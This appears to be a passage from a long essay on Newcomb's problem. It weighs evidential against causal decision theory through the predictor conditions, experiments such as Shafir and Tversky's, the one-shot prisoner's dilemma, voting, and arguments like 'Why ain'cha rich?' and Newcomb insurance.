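Nozick says that the being "has often correctly predicted your choices in the past", so a reader might imagine that some of those choices involved the same boxes. But this ambiguity can't fully explain the disagreement about Newcomb's problem, because people continue to disagree when an author rules out a second game. Neal explicitly rules one out and still finds no consensus after 57 years of debate.

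The comparison with game theory is also limited, because the two games require very different chances of another round. The copying predictor in the five-game series plays tit for tat, repeating the other player's previous move. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual silence is worth 3 to each player and mutual informing 1, while someone who informs alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Staying silent against a tit-for-tat player is then the best plan only if the chance of another round is always at least two in three. With Newcomb's prizes, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to make taking one box the best plan against the copying predictor.

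Bermúdez, whom thiagovscoelho quotes, objects to treating Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma as the same problem. In his view, the prisoner's dilemma requires each prisoner to regard the other's choice as independent of her own. If the prisoners are confident that they reason alike, each faces a problem of "parametric choice", in which she chooses against a given set of probabilities instead of against another player. The predictor also has no preferences about the outcome. Game theory explains cooperation by showing that it serves both players' interests, so it can't explain why a predictor with no interests would reward one-boxing. This objection doesn't affect CDT's calculations for a repeated game, which need only some rule connecting today's choice with the next forecast.

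One can give the predictor preferences, but only rather special ones make the problem a prisoners' dilemma. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) counts only versions in which both sides would rather have one box taken and predicted than two taken and predicted, even though two taken and predicted is the equilibrium. A predictor would fit if it wanted to keep its million but wanted even more for people to leave the $1,000 behind. A predictor that only wanted to be right would be equally happy with either outcome, so it would not fit.

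The *Philosophy of Science* paper adds that accurate prediction needs no supernatural powers, since the players in a symmetrical game will behave alike. This might explain a record in which everybody makes the same choice. It doesn't explain how a predictor could tell one-boxers from two-boxers among people playing the same game, the skill EDT's calculation depends on.

### Whether one-boxing is a habit from repeated dealings

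We mostly deal with people who will remember how we behaved. Someone who passes up small advantages often does better in the long run, because others come to trust her. If she has made a habit of this, leaving the $1,000 may feel right even when she has been told that nobody will ever respond to her choice.

The smoking lesion gives this idea some support, since far fewer people are drawn to the evidential answer there than in Newcomb's problem. One difference is that the predictor resembles a person who judges you and treats you accordingly, whereas a lesion doesn't respond to anyone's character. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, also starts from the observation that evidential reasoning is more attractive in some cases than in others, but explains it differently. She thinks people are drawn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because the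 prisoners together have the power to bring about an outcome they agree on. People may naturally, but wrongly, assume they share such a power with the predictor.

Her account doesn't need repetition, so the contrast with the smoking case can't decide between it and the habit explanation. Experiments in which people cooperate over a long series can't decide between them either. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the two often cooperated, although by backward induction they should have informed every time. John Nash remarked that rational behaviour in such a series can differ from rational behaviour in a single game. The experiment shows how two people played a series, but not whether they would have carried the same habits into a game they knew to be the only one.

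The one-boxers who sent Gardner their calculations were reasoning about a single game. This counts somewhat against the habit explanation, though people often find their arguments after making up their minds. Neal mentions another possibility, from Shafir and Tversky (1992), that uncertainty itself may incline people towards one-boxing. A better test would compare people who hear the usual story with people who are also told, emphatically, that they will never play again and that nobody will learn what they chose. If the habit explanation is right, fewer people in the second group should one-box, unless the habit is too strong for such assurances to affect it. Even a clear result would affect only how much weight to give the intuition, since EDT's calculation doesn't rely on that intuition.

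Repeated experience might not teach people to one-box anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that learn from rewards while a predictor responds to their policy, which is the probability they give each act. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. Always one-boxing earns 10 a round and always two-boxing earns 5, but under any given policy, two-boxing earns 5 more on average than one-boxing. A program that keeps trying both acts and increasingly favours the one with the higher estimated value can therefore settle only on two-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task, and with a sufficiently accurate predictor the program would learn to one-box. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning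 Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies. With prizes of $1 and $10, it one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. But its designers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn from repeated play.

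## Checking experiments and everyday cases against the conditions

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has ever faced a decision that meets all these conditions. Ahmed, writing about a 90 percent accurate predictor, calls Newcomb's problem "a science-fictional situation" that no real person has faced or ever will. He means only the version with boxes, since he thinks prisoner's dilemmas and elections can have the same structure. Bermúdez doubts those cases too. In 2018, after rejecting all the everyday examples proposed by then, he challenged his opponents to describe in full a decision problem that meets the conditions and to explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities the problem requires.

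Neal offers his category-based predictor as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge. He thinks it "pretty much certain" that ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements would make such a predictor accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. He is less sure that participants would apply its accuracy to themselves, and he doubts that anyone will ever stage the experiment, but he only needs it to be imaginable without assuming anything fantastic. This meets the challenge as long as "rational" doesn't mean perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person who knew she was perfectly rational could work out her choice in advance, so making it would tell her nothing new.

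*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* suggests a cheaper method. If there were a safe way to block someone's memory for a day, an organiser could run the game on two successive days and fill the second day's box according to the first day's choice. The participant would only have to be reasonably confident that this had happened, and the other players she had watched could be paid actors. But the first day's choice is a good guide to the second only if the two days seem alike to her, in which case she can't tell which day it is. If it is the first day, one-boxing puts a million in tomorrow's box. So if she thinks the probability that it is the first day is above about one in a thousand, CDT recommends one-boxing too.

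The same commentary mentions Michael Resnik's suggestion that Calvinists who believe in predestination face a real Newcomb problem. God has already decided who will be saved, a virtuous life is a sign of being among them, and sinning is more enjoyable. In the usual doctrine, however, people's virtue results from God's choice, rather than his choice resting on foresight of their virtue. The case is therefore closer to the smoking lesion, and a believer who already knows her own inclinations may learn little more from her acts.

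### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

The best-known experiment is in Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). As Neal describes it, 40 people first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas on a computer. They then read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. The program's supposed record was that 92 percent of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. Sixty-five percent of the participants took only the second box.

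On those figures, EDT and CDT do conflict. EDT values the acts at

one-boxing: 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

two-boxing: 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points

while CDT puts two-boxing ahead by 20 points. The stated accuracies, 92 percent for one-boxers and 83 percent for two-boxers, are unequal, but their average is far above the 0.54 that these prizes require. The experimenters also took some care over causal independence. Participants told the person in charge what they had chosen before pressing a key to see the result, so that they wouldn't suspect the program of changing its guess.

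The program didn't exist, but participants seem to have believed it did. EDT works with a person's beliefs even when they are false, so the lie doesn't remove the conflict. The low stakes are a bigger problem. Participants earned about $6 on average for the whole session, and Neal estimates that this last question was worth around a dollar. If 250 points came to a dollar, leaving the 20 points cost eight cents, and a participant might give that up out of curiosity about the program or just to finish. The whole session took about 40 minutes, so nobody had long to deliberate.

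It is also unclear whether participants could apply the program's record to themselves. Ahmed speculates that they thought the program was detecting their initial inclinations. If so, they could have noticed those inclinations themselves, and taking both boxes would have been rational under EDT. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this. Participants knew how they had answered the earlier questions, so they knew roughly which category the program would have put them in. But they probably didn't know how people with similar answers choose between the boxes, and that ignorance is enough to keep the theories in conflict.

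The experiment can still show how people choose between small sums when they believe they face an accurate predictor. Even this evidence is weak, because with 26 one-boxers out of 40, the 95 percent confidence interval for the one-boxing rate runs from about 48 to 79 percent.

It shows less about why they choose as they do. Shafir and Tversky attribute the choices to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence something already settled, without really believing that it can. They had found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, but defect when they do know it, whichever choice it was. Their companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, treats such patterns as violations of the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if you would prefer an option whether you knew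 that an event had occurred or knew that it hadn't, you should also prefer it when you don't know. But a follower of EDT would also take one box while its contents are unknown and both if she knew them, so we can't distinguish her from a quasi-magical thinker by her choices alone.

A real predictor might have worked fairly well. Looking back at the answers, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. These rates are probably too high, as Neal points out, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

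### Later experiments

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies in which the money was imaginary. Participants read about a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has already paid $1 million into their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. In the first study, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which corresponds to one-boxing. In the second, 61 of 92 took it.

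Only three things had changed. In the second story, the researchers explained that the machine used information it had collected before the show, to rule out backward causation. They also asked participants comprehension questions about all four outcomes, whereas the first study had asked only about the two in which the machine is right. And they recruited participants through a different website. The researchers suspect that the questions mattered most, because answering them drew attention to the outcomes in which the machine is wrong. They think people tend to treat a very strong correlation as if it were causal, and that thinking about those outcomes weakens this tendency. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the studies can't show which was responsible. They also excluded about 71 percent of the people they recruited, mostly for failing checks on attention and comprehension,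 so the results describe unusually careful readers.

The story leaves one condition open, which is whether the machine predicts both choices accurately. Its two million predictions without a mistake show this only if a fair number of the people whose choices it predicted refused the money, and participants had to assume that they did.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes experiments with real money. One box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, supposedly depending on an AI system's prediction. The largest study divided 601 people into four groups. In the first group, who only read that an AI had predicted their choice, 45 percent took one box. The second group first chatted with a language model, which asked about an expensive purchase and ended by saying it knew what they would do. In that group, 42 percent took one box. For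 the other two groups, a random device determined whether the second box held $3. In each of these groups, 15.3 percent still took only one box, although neither EDT nor CDT recommends that.

No AI predicted anything in these experiments, and the researchers deliberately gave no accuracy. They asked participants afterwards how often the AI would match their choice, and the average answer was about 62 percent. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing only if the accuracy is above two thirds. At 0.62, it gives

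one-boxing: 0.62 × $3 = $1.86

two-boxing: $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some individuals may have had estimates high enough for EDT to recommend one box, but the averages don't support explaining the one-boxing as EDT applied to the participants' stated beliefs. Naito and Shirado think a shift towards evidential reasoning explains it, and they may be right about how people felt. By the standard definition, though, a participant who thought the AI was 62 percent accurate was not facing a Newcomb problem.

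They also wrote three stories from everyday life, and each breaks a condition:

- A company has decided whether to offer you a job after predicting whether you will interview elsewhere, and you now have another interview to accept or decline. The two jobs are equally attractive, so if the first offer is already yours, the second interview may be worth nothing to you, and accepting it no longer clearly dominates.
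- A phone company has given a discount to customers it expects to use little data, and you can now claim a free data coupon. The forecast concerns your data use, which you already know, so claiming the coupon gives you little further evidence about the discount.
- A freelancing platform gives priority for a well-paid task to people it expects not to apply for a second, badly paid one. The platform studies its users' history, so today's application may affect tomorrow's forecast.

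Across the three stories, 26.7 percent chose the equivalent of taking one box when an AI had made the forecast, 36.6 percent when a human expert had, and 10.6 percent when there was no forecast.

In a final study, 201 people played five rounds. For about half of them, the supposed AI predicted two-boxing every time, so anyone who took one box got nothing. In the fifth round, 30.6 percent of this group still took one box. Participants didn't know that the predictions were fixed, so in earlier rounds they could have taken one box in the hope of improving the next prediction. With these prizes, that choice is rational under CDT if it raises the next round's chance of a full box by more than a third, but CDT can't justify one-boxing in a round known to be the last.

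Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, tracked people's mouse movements while they read about the task and while they decided, and predicted their decisions with 73 percent accuracy. To turn this into a Newcomb problem, an experimenter would have to base the predictions only on movements made before the box was filled, then give people time to think again. The experimenter would also have to measure accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers. If both accuracies were near 73 percent, that would be more than enough for EDT and CDT to conflict over the standard prizes.

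### The prisoner's dilemma played once

A prisoner's dilemma requires another person rather than a machine, and Neal gives an example with Newcomb's payoffs. Alice and Sue are embezzlers about to flee to different countries. Each has arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. On the last morning, each learns that she can cancel that payment and send $1,000 to herself instead. Leaving the payment alone is cooperating, and changing it is defecting. Alice's four possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and Sue's decision takes the place of the forecast.

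CDT recommends defecting, because Alice can't affect what Sue does and is $1,000 better off either way. For EDT, let p be Alice's initial probability that Sue will cooperate, and suppose that her own choice would shift it by δ in either direction:

Pr(Sue cooperates | Alice cooperates) = p + δ

Pr(Sue cooperates | Alice defects) = p − δ

The values are then

V(cooperating) = (p + δ) × $1,000,000

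V(defecting) = (p − δ) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and cooperating is better when 2δ × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, which means that δ must be above 0.0005. This is David Lewis's argument in numbers. He regarded each prisoner as a rough simulation of the other, and noted that the simulation needn't be good. Sue's choice matches Alice's with an average accuracy of ½ + δ, so the threshold is the familiar 0.5005.

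Alice's choice can shift her opinion of Sue if she thinks they are the same sort of person and doesn't know how such people behave. Neal calculates that if her knowledge is equivalent to having watched *a* people cooperate and *a* defect, δ is 1/(4*a* + 2). EDT therefore recommends cooperating unless her knowledge amounts to having watched about a thousand people.

The threshold is this low only because of Newcomb's payoffs. With the more typical payoffs of the tit-for-tat example (5, 3, 1 and 0) and p at one half, EDT recommends cooperating only when δ is above 0.214. Even someone who starts out treating every rate of cooperation as equally likely has a δ of only 0.167. Their expected value under EDT is 2 for cooperating and about 2.33 for defecting, so EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does. Many prisoner's dilemmas between strangers therefore don't meet the requirement that EDT and CDT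 conflict.

Bermúdez objects that the two problems require different beliefs. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is puzzling because all four outcomes are possible, including the two in which one player cooperates and the other defects. If the players are confident enough that they are replicas of each other for the case to resemble Newcomb's problem, those two outcomes are ruled out. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replies that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The calculation supports Lewis, because with Newcomb's payoffs an average accuracy of 0.6 is more than enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, and the players then still have a large chance of choosing differently. Bermúdez also argues that a prisoner's dilemma must be a strategic choice. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology, since it doesn't settle what Alice should do or whether EDT and CDT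 disagree about it.

The other conditions hold because Neal stipulates them. The embezzlers care only about their own money, will never meet this situation again, and needn't fear retaliation or a bad reputation. Real people are rarely like this. Cooperating costs Alice $1,000 and gives Sue a million, so if Alice valued each of Sue's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent, CDT would also recommend cooperating.

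### One prediction for everybody

Neal sees another difference between Sue and a predictor. Sue knows nothing about Alice in particular, and her choice would predict any similar embezzler's choice equally well. To study this kind of case, he invented an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody.

The predictor estimates the base rate q, the share of the population who would one-box. If q is above one half, it puts the million in everyone's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. It tells participants a number R and says truthfully that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which. People's choices may depend on the R they hear, so the predictor first tests different values on samples of people until it finds one for which this statement is true.

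This fails the condition of equal accuracy as badly as possible. If most people one-box, the forecast is right for every one-boxer and wrong for every two-boxer. If most people two-box, the reverse is true. In both cases the accuracies are 100 and 0 percent, which average to one half, the same as for a predictor with no skill. Someone who knew q would learn nothing more about the forecast from her own choice, so under both theories she should take both boxes.

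A participant who doesn't know q is in a different position. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that one-boxers are the majority or the minority, and considers herself typical. Her probability of one-boxing is then R if q = R, and 1 − R if q = 1 − R. The box is full exactly when q = R, so by Bayes' rule

Pr(full | one-boxing) = ½R / [½R + ½(1 − R)] = R

The same calculation for two-boxing gives

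Pr(empty | two-boxing) = ½R / [½R + ½(1 − R)] = R

She therefore assigns probability R to the forecast being right whether she takes one box or two, although forecasts don't have that accuracy for either act in any actual population. If R is 0.8, EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

The result depends on her starting with even odds. If R is 0.8 and she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that one-boxers are the majority, the forecast is right with probability 0.5 if she one-boxes and about 0.94 if she two-boxes. EDT still favours one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $500,000, compared with about $60,000 for two-boxing.

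It also depends on her thinking that she is typical. There is only one category here, so a participant must know which one she is in. Neal therefore suggests a population that hardly anyone has opinions about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week. Philosophy students would be a poor choice, since they may know how their colleagues choose.

But this predictor is the easiest to build, because it doesn't have to examine anybody. It also separates two facts that usually go together in Newcomb's problem: each participant's choice is good evidence about her box, yet within any one population, the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

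### Voting in a large election

Ahmed treats voting as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but Neal thinks it is closer to the impersonal problem. Suppose you support a referendum that passes only if more than half of eligible voters say yes, so opponents can stay at home. If you vote, that is evidence that people like you are voting too, so the referendum is more likely to pass. EDT may therefore recommend voting even though your vote will almost certainly make no difference. The referendum passing corresponds to the full box, and staying at home corresponds to taking the extra $1,000.

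Suppose the policy is worth $100 to you, voting takes $10 of your time, and a million people are eligible. If you treat every possible share of yes votes as equally likely, the probability that the policy passes is 75 percent given that you vote for it and 25 percent given that you don't. Under EDT, that difference is worth $50, so you should vote. Under CDT, only your chance of deciding the result counts, and that chance is about one in a million, which makes your vote worth a hundredth of a cent.

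However, voters usually know a good deal about how others will behave. If your knowledge is equivalent to having watched 500 people vote yes and 500 stay at home, your choice changes the probability of success only from about 48.7 to 51.3 percent. Voting is now worth about $2.50 under EDT, and staying at home is the better choice under both theories. An opinion poll weakens the conflict between the theories in the same way as a glimpse into the opaque box.

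The condition about motives fails even more often. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting makes sense for people who care about others. In a larger electorate, your vote is less likely to decide the result, but more people benefit if it does, and these effects roughly cancel out. If the policy is worth $100 to each of the million people and you value their dollars at half your own, CDT puts the expected benefit of your vote at about $50, so you have an ordinary causal reason to vote. Elections also recur, so a person may vote to keep up a habit or a reputation.

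Another example from Neal shows how much EDT's advice depends on which group you take yourself to represent. Suppose tolerant people tend to be liberal and conscientious people tend to be conservative. You are both tolerant and conscientious, and you support the liberal candidate. Conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as you do, but other people don't. Your voting is then evidence that many conscientious people will vote, most of them for the other side. EDT therefore tells you to stay at home even if voting costs nothing, while CDT recommends voting if the cost is small enough. Neal finds EDT's reasoning bizarre. Here, unlike in the usual case, the act that CDT favours is the one that might help your side.

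### The cases side by side

In all the cases below, the choice is evidence about an outcome but doesn't affect it, except in the referendum, where it has a tiny chance of doing so. The last column shows whether EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

| Case | Free choice, with time to think | Equal accuracy | Only own money matters, with linear utility | Single play | Accuracy holds for the chooser | Conflict |
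|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neal's category-based predictor | Yes | Yes, by design | Stipulated | Yes | If she doesn't know how her category chooses | Yes |
| Shafir and Tversky | Little time | No: 92% and 83%, both invented | Doubtful, with about $1 at stake | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if they believed the figures |
| Naito and Shirado, 601 people | Little time | No accuracy given | Doubtful, with at most $4 at stake | Yes | Average guess of 62% | Not at the average guess |
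| The two embezzlers | Some hours | Only if p is one half | Stipulated | Stipulated | If she thinks Sue is like her | If δ is above 0.0005 |
| Impersonal problem | Yes | No: 100% and 0% | Stipulated | Yes | If she thinks she is typical and has even odds on the majority | Yes |
| Referendum | Yes | No | Only for selfish voters | No | Depends on polls and on whom she resembles | Only if she knows little about how others will vote |

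## What each side argues when every condition holds

Suppose someone stages Newcomb's problem so that every condition holds, with a predictor that is 90 percent accurate whether the person takes one box or both. One-boxing then has the higher expected value under EDT, by $799,000, while two-boxing has the higher expected value under CDT, by $1,000. Both sides understand the setup, so each has to explain what is wrong with the other's way of choosing.

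### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If 1,000 people play and half of them one-box, the one-boxers leave with $900,000 on average and the two-boxers with $101,000. One-boxers argue from this gap that two-boxing is not the smart choice, an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?"

Ahmed and Price's argument from average returns turns this taunt into a serious objection. Everybody can see the averages in advance, so anyone who follows CDT knowingly chooses the option that does worse on average. The argument works only if the predictor is accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, since otherwise one-boxers might not do better. The accuracy must also apply to the participant herself. As Neal puts the one-boxer's case, if you have no reason to think you are exceptional, you seem to be deciding to be poor when you decide to take both boxes.

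Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, accepted in the 1970s that two-boxers end up poorer, but they denied that this makes two-boxing irrational. They argued that if somebody is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis gave much the same answer in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?", named after the one-boxers' taunt. He said that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in their boxes when they chose. By 1974, some readers of Gardner's column already favoured taking both boxes, though they regretted that rational people would do worse than irrational ones.

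On its own, this reply will persuade only people who already think one-boxing is irrational. Wells and Gallow have a version that doesn't depend on that. They say the comparison is unfair because the two groups had different opportunities. Among the 1,000 players, 450 one-boxers and 50 two-boxers faced a full box, and for the other 500 the proportions were reversed:

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
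|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| People with a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| People with an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

Among people who had the same opportunity, the two-boxers got $1,000 more. This reply relies on causal independence. If one-boxing helped to fill the box, a full box would be partly the result of choosing well, not just an opportunity that some people happened to have.

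A one-boxer can answer that the participant doesn't know which kind of box she has, but does know how each group fares on average. That is true, but those averages are exactly the values that EDT assigns to the two acts. Anyone who doubts that EDT uses the right probabilities has the same reason to doubt that the averages should guide the participant's choice. So the taunt illustrates EDT's reasoning vividly but adds little independent support for it.

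The result also depends on which people one compares. In Neal's impersonal problem, where one forecast covers everybody, the taunt fails because two-boxers are always richer than the one-boxers in their population. But suppose we combine two populations of 1,000 people, one with 800 one-boxers where everyone's opaque box is full, and another with 800 two-boxers where everyone's opaque box is empty. One-boxers now average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A two-boxer will say that only the comparison within a population matters, because nobody can choose which population to belong to.

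The taunt sounds much weaker in the smoking case, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. A non-smoker could ask a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?" The smoker can reply that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Neal thinks this reply is just as good if the lesion works by affecting which decision rule people follow. If you noticed that the people you consider rational get cancer more often than those you consider irrational, you would hardly try to avoid cancer by acting in ways you thought irrational. A one-boxer can agree, since she doesn't think one-boxing is irrational.

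### Whether a two-boxer has an intelligible aim

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, the philosopher Harold Noonan bases his argument against two-boxing on what a participant could say she was trying to achieve once she had decided to take both boxes, rather than on a comparison between groups of people.

Lewis remarked that one-boxers are moved by indicative conditionals, such as "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire," while two-boxers are moved by counterfactual ones, such as "If I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both." The first is about what the agent should expect on learning that she has one-boxed. The second is about what a different choice would have brought, with the contents of the box held fixed.

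Noonan accepts that people can have counterfactual aims. He imagines a businessman who wants only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes that his rival would have made $1 million. Together, his aim and his belief give him an aim that isn't counterfactual, to make more than $1 million. This rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to prefer either of the other two. Noonan concludes that a counterfactual aim can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces an aim that she can state without a counterfactual and that the act fulfils.

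A participant who has decided to take both boxes wants to get more than she would by taking one. She now believes the opaque box is empty, so she thinks one-boxing would get her nothing, and her aim is then just to get more than nothing. But she still accepts the indicative conditional that if she one-boxes, she will very probably get a million, so one-boxing would serve that aim too. A committed one-boxer doesn't have this problem, because she can say that she is aiming for a million and doesn't expect to get it by taking both.

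The argument relies on the predictor being nearly infallible and on the participant caring only about her total winnings. If she cared about anything else, she could say that she wanted the particular banknotes in the transparent box.

That second requirement reveals a weakness. Suppose we replace the $1,000 with a concert ticket that is worth as much to the two-boxer. The utilities are the same, so EDT and CDT give the same advice as before. But she now has a plain aim, to go to the concert, and one-boxing would not achieve it. Noonan could reply that a million dollars matters more than a concert. But that is the usual expected-utility argument, and he set out to show that every reason for two-boxing is an equally good reason for one-boxing. It is hard to believe that the truth of that claim depends on whether the smaller prize is a ticket or its value in cash.

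A causal decision theorist will also reject the principle itself, because it allows an act to be justified only by what the agent expects if she performs it, in the indicative sense.

### The friend who can see into the box

The best-known argument for two-boxing is that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 and knew this when she chose.

Nozick illustrated this point in 1969, as Neal recounts, by imagining a friend on the far side of the boxes. The back of the opaque box is open, so the friend can see whether it holds the million. He isn't allowed to speak, but the participant knows he would tell her to take both boxes whether he saw the million or nothing. Since his advice would be the same either way, she could reason like this even if there were no friend.

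This argument works only if the contents are fixed and beyond her influence. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, challenged that assumption in a letter to Gardner's column. He suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until somebody opens it, as some physicists say that an electron doesn't pass through one slit or the other until someone measures it. Nozick asked whether it would make any difference if the far side of the box were transparent and someone had been staring into it for a week. On Kalelkar's view it should make a difference, but it doesn't seem to.

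The argument also relies on the condition that the participant can't see the contents. If she could, following EDT would lead her to take the friend's advice. A follower of EDT can therefore say that the advice is right for someone who knows what the friend knows, because her choice is no longer evidence about the box for him, though it still is for her. A second friend who wanted her to be rich but hadn't looked would be delighted to hear that she had one-boxed.

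That makes the one-boxer's position consistent, but it means she must ignore her friend's advice. The friend wants exactly what she wants and knows everything relevant that she knows, plus the one fact she would most like to know. In ordinary life, it would be very odd to ignore such a person's advice when you already knew what it was.

### Paying to find out

John Pollock applies the same thought to a genetic test. In his story, which Neal retells, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants. The participant finds out about the gene and can take a test for it, and she would learn from the result whether the opaque box is full. The test is free in one version of the story and costs $500 in another.

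Pollock thinks it is uncontroversial that she should take both boxes after the test, whichever variant it shows. But then she doesn't need the result, so she can take both boxes now and keep her $500.

The participant must get the test by rare luck, after the prediction has been made. As Neal points out, if many participants could take it, their choices would make the predictor's statistics unreliable. She must also be unable to know which variant she has without the test, or the predictor's general accuracy would not apply to her.

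Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test. Her choice is a symptom of what is in the box beforehand but not afterwards, so one act can be rational before the test and another after it. Anyone who insists that this change can't matter because her act has no influence on the box is assuming that EDT is false.

This is a fair reply to the claim that one-boxing is inconsistent. It leaves open what EDT would advise her to do about the test. She knows that she will take both boxes if she is tested, so EDT has three courses to compare:

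| Course | EDT value |
|---|---|
| Take one box without the test | $900,000 |
| Pay for the test, then take both boxes | $500,500 |
| Take both boxes without the test | $101,000 |

The middle figure is correct if she starts with even odds on the two variants and her willingness to be tested is no evidence of which one she has. If choosing the test were as strong a sign of an empty box as two-boxing usually is, the figure would be $100,500. In both cases, one-boxing without the test is best, so she wouldn't waste $500 by following EDT.

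Neal suggests that EDT would recommend paying for a similar test when a lesion affects people's decision rules, and then smoking whatever the result. That doesn't follow either. If abstaining is good enough news about a person's health, EDT will recommend abstaining and refusing the test.

EDT's advice is still awkward. In the table, paying for the test and then taking both boxes ranks far above just taking both, even though the test's only effect on her winnings is to reduce them by $500. Under EDT, she should also refuse the test if it is free. Under CDT, a free test is worth nothing to her, since she would take both boxes anyway, and she would never pay to avoid it.

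Neal suggests that arguments like Pollock's leave one-boxers unmoved because a single gene is easy to picture but unrealistic. If a predictor used statistics about people in Toronto, your choice might be linked to theirs through the climate, shared ancestors or a book that many Torontonians had bought. Nobody could list all these links. Neal thinks that if you knew what they were, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the links are, he concludes that you should also take both boxes when you don't know them.

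This partly meets a demand that Nozick made in Gardner's column. He said that anyone who produces a parallel case with a clear answer, and challenges the other side to find a difference, must also explain why the original case is less clear. The explanation must not contain a reason for deciding the original case differently. The number of possible causal links is a plausible explanation of that kind. But it fits people who are confused about the causes better than it fits Ahmed, who agrees that the choice has no effect on the box and still thinks the choice should be based on the evidence.

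### A bet on the predictor

Ahmed also tries to show that followers of CDT are open to the complaint that they could have done better. His example is a two-stage game called Newcomb insurance, which Neal examines in detail. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening a box, the participant must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

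Her total winnings are:

| Plan | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The bets would be fair if the accuracy were 0.75. At an accuracy of 0.9, betting that the forecast was right gains $15 on average, and the other bet loses $15. She has already made her choice by this stage, so under both theories she should bet that the forecast was right.

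Whether she took one box or both, if she bet right, she would have been $50 better off with the other box choice and the opposite bet, whatever the forecast was. So whichever box choice CDT recommends, she follows a plan that another plan dominates. Ahmed admits that the same is true of EDT. He wants to show only that the complaint can't be a reason to prefer CDT.

Neal objects that nobody could stage this game without fantastic technology. A participant who uses CDT to choose a whole plan in advance rejects the two dominated plans, which leaves the two that end with a bet against the predictor. If she leans towards both boxes, she gains evidence that the predictor expected this, and one box looks better. If she leans towards one box, both boxes look better. Neal imagines her with a button that switches her provisional choice and a hidden clock that will eventually make it final. She keeps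 pressing the button, and her final choice depends on when she last got distracted.

Her choice is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, and a predictor that works from categories will be right about her only half the time. So for the people whose theory the game is supposed to test, it violates the condition that the predictor's accuracy must apply to the person choosing. Neal argues that if the predictor can simulate her closely, CDT and EDT both lead her to take one box and bet that the forecast was right.

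The objection works against participants who choose a whole plan. It works less well against one who foresees that she will bet on the predictor when the time comes. She considers only the plans that end with that bet, and under CDT she should take one box if she thinks a forecast of one-boxing is more likely than not, and both boxes otherwise. Leaning toward either choice makes that choice look better, so she doesn't go back and forth. Ahmed's $50 shortfall arises for her. Neal doubts that a careful person would let a first impression settle the matter, but that doesn't show nobody could predict her.

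A causal decision theorist has a simpler answer. She objects to one-boxing in the standard problem because the participant turns down a dominating act in a single choice. She never does that herself in the insurance game. For example, once she has taken one box, betting that the forecast was wrong would bring her $75, while betting that it was right would bring her $125 or lose her $75, so neither bet dominates. She is worse off only compared with another pair of choices, and she never had to choose between pairs.

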